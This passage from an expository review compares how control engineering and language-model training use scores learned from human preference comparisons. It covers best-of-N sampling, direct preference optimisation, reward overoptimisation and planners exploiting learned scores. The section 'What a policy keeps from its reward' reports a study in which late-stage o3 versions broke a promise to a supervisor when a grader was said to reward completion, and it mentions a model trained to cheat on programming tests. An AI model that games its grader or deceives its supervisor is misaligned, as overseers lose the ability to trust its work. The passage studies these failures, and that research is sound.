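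In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, this method reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model, needed 200. However, the dynamics model had already used 1,000 runs, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration, so for a single user the new method needed about three times as many runs in total. Liu, Datta and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many users. If each user needed the same number of runs, the new method would need fewer in total from the sixth user onward, even if PEBBLE could reuse its exploration too. When the maze was visible only as an image, the new method succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, or 69 per cent with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded despite having more runs. All the labels were generated by a formula and contained no errors.

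*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) plans only while labels are still coming in, then switches to a trained policy, which is faster to run. It scores a plan by adding up the predicted rewards, an estimate of the reward beyond the planning horizon, and bonuses for uncertainty in the learned networks. The bonuses lead the planner to try behaviour that the networks can learn from. For labelling, it chooses pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty.

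UBP2 averaged a 76 per cent success rate over the whole of training on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. Two methods without a dynamics model averaged 62 and 61 per cent. UBP2 also reached high success rates sooner on nine of the ten tasks.

Planning by itself explains little of this advantage. The same planner averaged 63 per cent without the bonuses and the special choice of pairs, and 69 per cent with the bonuses alone. The learned score seems to have been most useful here for deciding what to try next, which a control engineer's learned cost is not usually used for. Extending the planning horizon from 7 to 11 steps improved the results on the three tasks tested, but going further would require much more computation. The labels in this study also came from a formula.

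### Choosing among several answers

With a language model, engineers can leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model each time a user asks a question. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Bakshi and Bose note that MPPI does the same with plans as the temperature approaches zero.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the better of two answers 10 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores that answer higher, the user receives it 34 per cent of the time with four samples and 81 per cent with 16. This requires no training, but the language model has to write 16 answers to deliver one, and drawing more samples can make the results worse if the reward model is wrong. Robots can use the same method, with a general-purpose policy proposing several actions and a learned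 scorer picking one.

Other methods apply the score while the model is still writing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for choosing each new token, a word or part of a word. The rule multiplies the token's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of the reward for the text so far. As in MPC, the score affects every step. But the reward model learned from complete answers, so its score for a partial answer may mean little. The exact rule would average over every possible continuation, which is far too much to compute. A predictive controller has a similar problem at the end of its horizon, and the usual remedy is a terminal cost.

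Chittepu and colleagues also add a safety limit without retraining the language model. They rank answers by $r-\mu c$, where $r$ is a learned score for helpfulness and $c$ is a learned score for harm. They adjust $\mu$ on a small set of prompts until the average harm is within the limit. For example, an answer with helpfulness 3 and harm 2 beats one with helpfulness 2 and harm 0 if $\mu=0$, but loses if $\mu=1$. In their tests, best-of-N with this score gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the run-time methods, and came close to methods that retrain the language model.

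This is the closest equivalent in language models to adding a constraint to MPC. It is much weaker because the limit applies to the average over many answers, so a single answer can exceed it, whereas an MPC constraint applies to every predicted step.

### Fitting the policy directly to the labels

*Direct preference optimisation*, the one-stage method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, uses no separate reward model, even during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents the usual pipeline as a control problem with a Kullback–Leibler penalty and derives direct preference optimisation from the solution to that problem.

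The derivation starts from the exponential formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum in the denominator, which runs over all possible answers and is therefore impossible to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

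$$P(A\succ B)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right).$$

Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ until these probabilities fit the labels, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. In the example with two answers, suppose that $\tau=1$ and training raises the probability of the better answer from 10 to 45 per cent. The probability of the ordinary answer falls from 90 to 55 per cent, so the difference inside the sigmoid is $\log 4.5-\log 0.61=2.0$. The same reward difference led to 45 per cent when there was a separate reward model.

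The cancellation is a second reason to compare behaviour from a common start. In control engineering, a common start makes the labels easier to interpret. Here the method depends on it, because the two unknown values of $Z$ would remain in the formula if people compared answers to different prompts.

Direct preference optimisation removes a training stage and a large network, but it is less flexible. Its basic form learns only from the labelled pairs, whereas a separate reward model can score new answers that the policy generates during training. Labels without errors also cause separation here, as they do when fitting a cost. If people always choose the better answer, training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100 per cent, however large $\tau$ is. The penalty then no longer keeps the policy near the reference, so early stopping or some other regulariser is needed.

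### What a policy keeps from its reward

After ordinary training, a policy's behaviour is the main evidence of what it has learned, but this evidence can be misleading. One policy may have learned the intended task, while another has learned to produce whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its output. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

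Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

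| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over the run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives a simple example. When a late version was asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, it answered 4.

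Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its two copies differed on one matter of style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy follow the grader instead of the developer's intention. It is less direct evidence about rewards learned from human comparisons, because the run was meant to improve capabilities and the tested versions had not had safety training, which might change the result. Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often after reading the documents than that version had before, so the documents probably also drew attention to honesty in general.

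A predictive controller is designed to minimise its learned cost function, even where that function differs from what the expert wanted. But the engineer knows what the function is, and can change it and see the effect at the next step. To find out what o3 was following, the researchers had to train pairs of copies on opposite claims and compare their behaviour.

### Necessity and habit

Much of the difference between the fields comes from the problems they work on. An industrial plant often has a usable model, limits it must not cross, and parts that wear out, so it is worth keeping the cost function and the model in the running system. A robot that sees through a camera is much harder to model, and so is a conversation, where the next state depends on what the user types. A chatbot also answers many people with one policy, so its developers have good reason to do the computationally heavy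 optimisation once, in training.

The other differences are mostly a matter of habit. A control engineer whose processor is too slow for MPC could train a policy on the learned cost in simulation, and retrain it when the plant changes. Reinforcement-learning researchers could keep the reward model after training and use it to flag actions with unusually low scores for a person to check. Control engineers could also borrow the reference policy from Bakshi and Bose, who sample plans close to those of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. This gives the search a sensible starting point and a way to measure how far it has moved from it. In a plant, a controller that operators already trust could serve as the reference.

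## When the learned score is optimised hard

Every fitted score is wrong about some behaviours. A controller that minimises the score at each step searches for the best-scoring behaviour, and so does an algorithm that trains a policy on the score. Both therefore tend to find behaviours that score better than they should. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

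### Early evidence from Pong and chatbots

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a reward model only to labels from the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward from the early labels, and no new labels were arriving by the time the policy played well enough for the missing part to matter. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

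Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the gold model to track true quality.

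True quality first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The formula for best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

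Neither searching at run time nor training a policy with reinforcement learning was clearly safer in a direct comparison. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than search did for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. At equal values of the learned score, the two methods gave similar results, although reinforcement learning was worse at first and reached a higher peak.

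Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, because random errors alone would not explain it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled pairs, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them worse. If each score were instead the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would still improve true quality, but by less than predicted.

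Larger reward models and more labels helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Penalising the divergence had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve true quality at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh labels should help more. If engineers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing.

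Methods that train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons cannot tell a policy anything about answers that appear in none of them, and $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ answers. Even a policy that knew the exact quality of all these answers could do no better than choose the best one. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log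 m}$ above average. A policy within a divergence of $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The divergence that the labels can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of their number. Doubling that divergence takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons, for example 360,000 instead of 600. In experiments with $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the policy's highest true quality grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. A gold model again supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers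 instead of training a policy.

True quality does not always fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This score still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

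### Opening the wrong drawer

Optimising a learned score can also make a robot succeed more often while failing more often in a particular way. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from *Robometer* (2026), which trains general-purpose reward models for robots on comparisons between trajectories. After training, the arm's success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer had risen by 10.9. When the simulator rewarded completion of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

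The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 per cent of trials to 24 per cent with the learned reward, and to 10 per cent with the completion reward.

The reward model had looked accurate before training, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, and these were easy to recognise. Successes scored higher than runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time.

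The exponential weights from the previous section explain the result. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer runs, even though successes scored slightly higher. Optimising more gently only slowed this change.

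An engineer can check for this by labelling and scoring one batch of the untrained policy's runs. The check took 120 to 512 runs, whereas training once took 5,040. It correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for use in simulation. After each run, the computer puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place, renders the images again and scores the new images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. With this method, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the completion reward.

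### Harder search against a learned score

Bakshi and Bose tested the other use of the score in November 2026. Their MPPI planner drew its 256 proposals around the plan of a *cloned* policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Lowering the temperature makes the planner optimise the score harder, because it shifts weight from all the proposals to the few that score best. The planner used the simulator itself to predict the robot's motion, so prediction errors could not affect the main results.

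The scorers were small neural networks. The researchers fitted them to 2,000 comparisons from an online crowd for two simulated walking robots, a half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For a robot arm, they used computed comparisons with random errors, and in some tests their own judgements of 300 pairs of clips, made without knowing the true ranking.

The table shows the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, and hard search uses 0.01.

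| | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 computed labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 computed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10 of 10) | 852 (10 of 10) | 1,051 (10 of 10) |
| Learned score, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
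| Learned score, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

On the half-cheetah, gentle search using the learned score did better than the cloned policy, but hard search did worse. With the true reward, hard search more than doubled the cloned policy's return, so the learned score caused the failure. The hopper is weaker evidence because hard search did badly there even with the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and often chose plans that made the hopper fall afterwards.

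For the drawer with human labels, the scorer predicted 97 per cent of the held-out labels correctly, the highest accuracy in the study, yet under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 computed labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer from 899 to 948 but cut it on the plate from 977 to 319. On the window-opening task, hard search helped with any number of labels, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered the return only slightly on that task, and choosing by score more than made up the loss.

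Within each task, the change in true return followed a curve of the form $ad-bd^2$, where $d$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal weights. Best-of-$n$ sampling in language models follows a curve of the same form. As $d$ increased, true return rose and then fell for the half-cheetah and the hopper, fell from the start for the drawer and the plate, and rose throughout for the window.

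The problem also appeared when other parts of the system were changed. A scorer that worked from camera images predicted 87 per cent of held-out labels, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one run out of ten. When a learned model of the robot's motion replaced the simulator, harder search cut the return on the drawer task from 842 to 650. The planner can also exploit mistakes in a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such exploitation is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from, and derives a planning horizon short enough to avoid a milder form of it.

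### Why accurate labels were not enough

Of the 300 drawer pairs that one researcher judged, 55 were too close to call. The other labels were almost all correct, agreeing with the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. Bakshi and Bose refitted the scorer to different versions of the same data to find out what was missing:

| Labels used | Runs that opened the drawer under hard search |
|---|---|
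| All 300 pairs, ordered by true return | 6 of 10 |
| 245 pairs, after removing 55 at random | 6 of 10 |
| Only the 245 pairs the person could decide, ordered by true return | 0 of 10 |

The failure therefore came from missing information about the order of close pairs, not from the number of labels or the person's few mistakes. This makes sense because the planner chooses among 256 slight variations of one plan, which differ from each other much less than most pairs of recorded clips do.

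It is also a problem for methods that deliberately give people easy comparisons, because a planner may need the answers to the hard ones. For close pairs, engineers could show people charts or slow-motion replays, or use a formula to rank the two items where one exists.

A scorer's accuracy on held-out labels does not measure how well it orders close variations. On the drawer, the scorer with 500 computed labels predicted 88 per cent of held-out labels, but its scores on the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The hopper's scorer had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward at each step of the recorded data, but 0.66 on the proposals. An engineer could not have told from the recorded-data figures which scorer was reliable for planning.

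Liu and colleagues point out that policy training also moves the policy away from the answers people compared, so a reward model that predicts preferences well on those answers may predict them poorly on new ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they fitted preferences led to similar policies across 12 control tasks.

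Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor training target. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. If their rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, the policy gradient is one hundredth of what it would be with rewards of 0 and 1, although the ranking is the same. Training can then be so slow that a less accurate reward model with larger differences between rewards gives better results. A predictive controller that finds the exact minimum does not have this problem, because it needs only the correct order.

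Razin and colleagues also note that training applies the reward model only to the policy's own answers, so accuracy on a general benchmark can be misleading. Both fields should therefore test the score on the behaviour it will rank, either the planner's proposals or the current policy's output.

### How much search a score can support

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage that a wrong score can do. Suppose there are $N$ proposals. Proposal $i$ has true return $J_i$, learned score $\hat J_i$ and error $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$. Let $w_i$ be its weight relative to an equal share, so that $w_i=1$ for every proposal if there is no search, and $w_i=N$ for the only proposal chosen if the planner puts all its weight on one. The predicted gain from searching, $\hat\Delta$, and the true gain, $\Delta$, are

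$$\hat\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\hat J_i,\qquad \Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)J_i.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors. Because the numbers $w_i-1$ add up to zero, subtracting the average error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ changes nothing:

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the size of such a sum of products, then gives

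$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le \sigma_e\, s,\qquad \sigma_e=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2},\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}.$$

The true gain therefore differs from the predicted gain by at most $\sigma_e s$, where $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors and $s$ is the distance the weights have moved. An error that is the same for every proposal does no harm because it adds nothing to the spread.

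Suppose the scores of 256 proposals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best one scores about 2.8 above average, but putting all the weight on it means moving a distance of 16, so the planner can guarantee a gain only if $\sigma_e$ is below 0.18. If the planner spreads the weight equally over the best quarter of the proposals, the predicted gain falls to 1.27 and the distance to 1.73, so a gain is guaranteed if $\sigma_e$ is below 0.73. The planner can therefore tolerate errors about four times as large when it averages many good proposals.

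If the engineer knows only that the errors have a spread of at most $\sigma$, the planner can guarantee a gain of $\hat\Delta-\sigma s$. The weights that make this as large as possible are

$$w_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\hat J_i-c}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $c$ makes the average weight equal to 1. These are called *chi-squared* weights because $s^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from equal weights. They rise in a straight line with the score, whereas the usual MPPI weights rise exponentially.

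For a given temperature, chi-squared weights maximise $\hat\Delta-\lambda s^2/2$. At that point, moving the weights slightly further adds $\lambda s$ to the predicted gain per unit of distance, but also adds $\sigma$ to the possible error. The planner should therefore stop when

$$\lambda s=\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search at all.

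Bakshi and Bose checked the rule on 2,042 states from the simulations, using the true spread of the errors, and its average return was never worse than that of equal weights. Hard search with exponential weights gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A planner that searches again at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

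However, the guarantee covers only the choice among proposals at one state. On the plate task, these choices still helped under hard search, and the loss came from what happened beyond the planner's horizon. A real robot also has to estimate the spread of its scorer's errors, because it does not know it.

### Comparing the remedies

The researchers tried several remedies. A *cautious ensemble* averages the scores from five scorers and subtracts one standard deviation of those scores. *Calibration* estimates the spread of the errors from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. For example, if the scorer orders 75 of the pairs correctly, its estimated correlation with true return is $\sin(\pi/4)=0.71$, and the estimated spread of the errors is 71 per cent of the spread of the scores. The planner then applies the stopping rule, and does not search if the scorer orders half the pairs or fewer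 correctly.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 computed labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5 of 10) | 211 (0 of 10) | 448 (7 of 10) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
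| Hard search, chi-squared weights, average of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 (6 of 10) | 219 (0 of 10) | 360 (7 of 10) |
| Stopping rule, calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer with computed labels but did little elsewhere. Bakshi and Bose suggest that there are two kinds of failure. On the drawer, hard search moved the arm into a part of the workspace missing from the labelled data. The five scorers disagreed there, so the penalty kept the planner away. On the plate and with human labels, the planner seemed to favour plans that looked good at first but did not hold up once it replanned. The scorers shared those mistakes, so their disagreement did not reveal them. In some settings, the true spread of the errors was 2.8 times the spread estimated from their disagreement.

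Calibration was the only remedy in the table that never failed on the arm tasks, but it helped mostly by preventing the planner from doing harm. With human labels, it turned the search off every time, which is why its score matches that of equal weights. The cloned policy alone did better than the calibrated planner in every column except the hopper's. An engineer with a good cloned policy may therefore be better off without a planner, unless the calibration pairs show that the scorer ranks its proposals well.

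A formula ranked the pairs in these tests, and calibration was less reliable when people did the ranking. When one of the researchers ranked 100 proposals to calibrate a scorer fitted to the same person's labels, the drawer opened in five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, there was almost no search and the drawer opened in all ten. A person's rankings cannot reveal a mistake that the person shares with the scorer. The researchers also called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which left mainly the easy pairs and made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to ten successes.

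Labelling the planner's own runs improved results the most. The researchers fitted a scorer to 250 recorded pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 pairs from those runs. Under hard search, this raised the return on the drawer from 504 to 834 with the same total number of labels. Adding a cautious ensemble raised it to 975, higher than the cloned policy's 898. El Hasnaouy and colleagues collect labels similarly, comparing runs of the latest learned controller with runs of other controllers. Christiano and colleagues proposed the same remedy after the Pong rallies.

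Optimism, by contrast, is dangerous once labelling has stopped. Nabail and colleagues use an uncertainty bonus while labels are coming in. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner with a similar bonus, but with a fixed scorer and no new labels. The planner opened the drawer in two of ten runs with computed labels and in none with human labels. It also failed without the bonus, so the failures were probably due more to the strength of its search than to its optimism.

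Neither planning with the score nor training a policy on it is safer in general, but planning makes some failures easier to correct. An engineer can raise a planner's temperature or return to the cloned policy immediately, whereas correcting a trained policy requires retraining it or restoring a saved earlier version. But a planner also searches for high scores again in every new situation, including untested ones, which a trained policy no longer does.

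The evidence on planners is still narrow. All the tasks were simulated, the scorers were small, most settings had only ten runs, and the human labels on the arm tasks came from the two researchers.

### Would a quadratic cost fail in the same way?

The control studies minimise their learned cost exactly, which is stronger optimisation than any sampling planner performs. Krupa and colleagues learned a quadratic cost from labels based on another quadratic cost, and their controllers still generally improved with more labels. There are good reasons to expect a quadratic cost to be more robust than a neural network.

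One reason is that, with positive weights, the cost is lowest at the target and rises in every direction away from it. A planner therefore cannot find a distant region with an excellent score like the one the robot arm found.

In the toy car example, even large errors in the weights can do limited damage. Suppose the person's true weights are $q=r=1$, and the controller plans far enough ahead to bring the error to zero. The true cost is 14 per cent above the minimum if the fitted ratio $q/r$ is ten times too high, and 42 per cent above it if the ratio is ten times too low. The car still reaches its target in both cases.

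Another reason is the small number of parameters. Bakshi and Bose combine their result with the bound by Zhu and colleagues to estimate how many labels make search safe when the score is a weighted sum of known features. The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of weights, apart from a small extra term, and to how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labelled runs did. The quadratic cost for three masses on springs has only 24 weights, so it should need far fewer labels than a similar score with thousands. However, the formula assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, and error-free labels violate this assumption.

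These arguments fail if a quadratic cost cannot express what the person wants. In that case, more labels reduce the error in the weights but not the error caused by the cost's quadratic form. This probably happened in Krupa and colleagues' settling-time test.

An experiment on the three masses could separate the effects of shape, size and form. Researchers would fit four kinds of cost to the same labels:

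| | About 20 parameters | Thousands of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Quadratic cost with positive weights | Input-convex neural network |
| Not convex | Neural network with two hidden units | Ordinary neural network |

Each cost would then guide the same sampling planner, starting from the same cloned controller. The researchers would lower the temperature in stages and compare the costs at equal distances $s$, since the same temperature can make the planner search harder under one cost than under another. At each stage, they would measure true performance and its correlation with the score on the planner's proposals. They would also minimise the quadratic cost exactly, as a predictive controller does.

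The researchers would run the test once with labels from a hidden quadratic formula and once with labels based on settling time, using 40 pairs and then 300. They would also repeat the test with labels from several people who had not designed it. They should keep the pairs that people label as ties, since close pairs mattered so much on the drawer.

If both convex costs held up under hard search and the others did not, convexity would be the main protection. If both costs with few parameters held up instead, the small number of parameters would be the main protection. If the quadratic cost held up with the quadratic formula but not with settling time, the safety of learned costs in control would depend mainly on whether the engineer had chosen the right form, and the controller would need to be tested under hard search before engineers relied on it.
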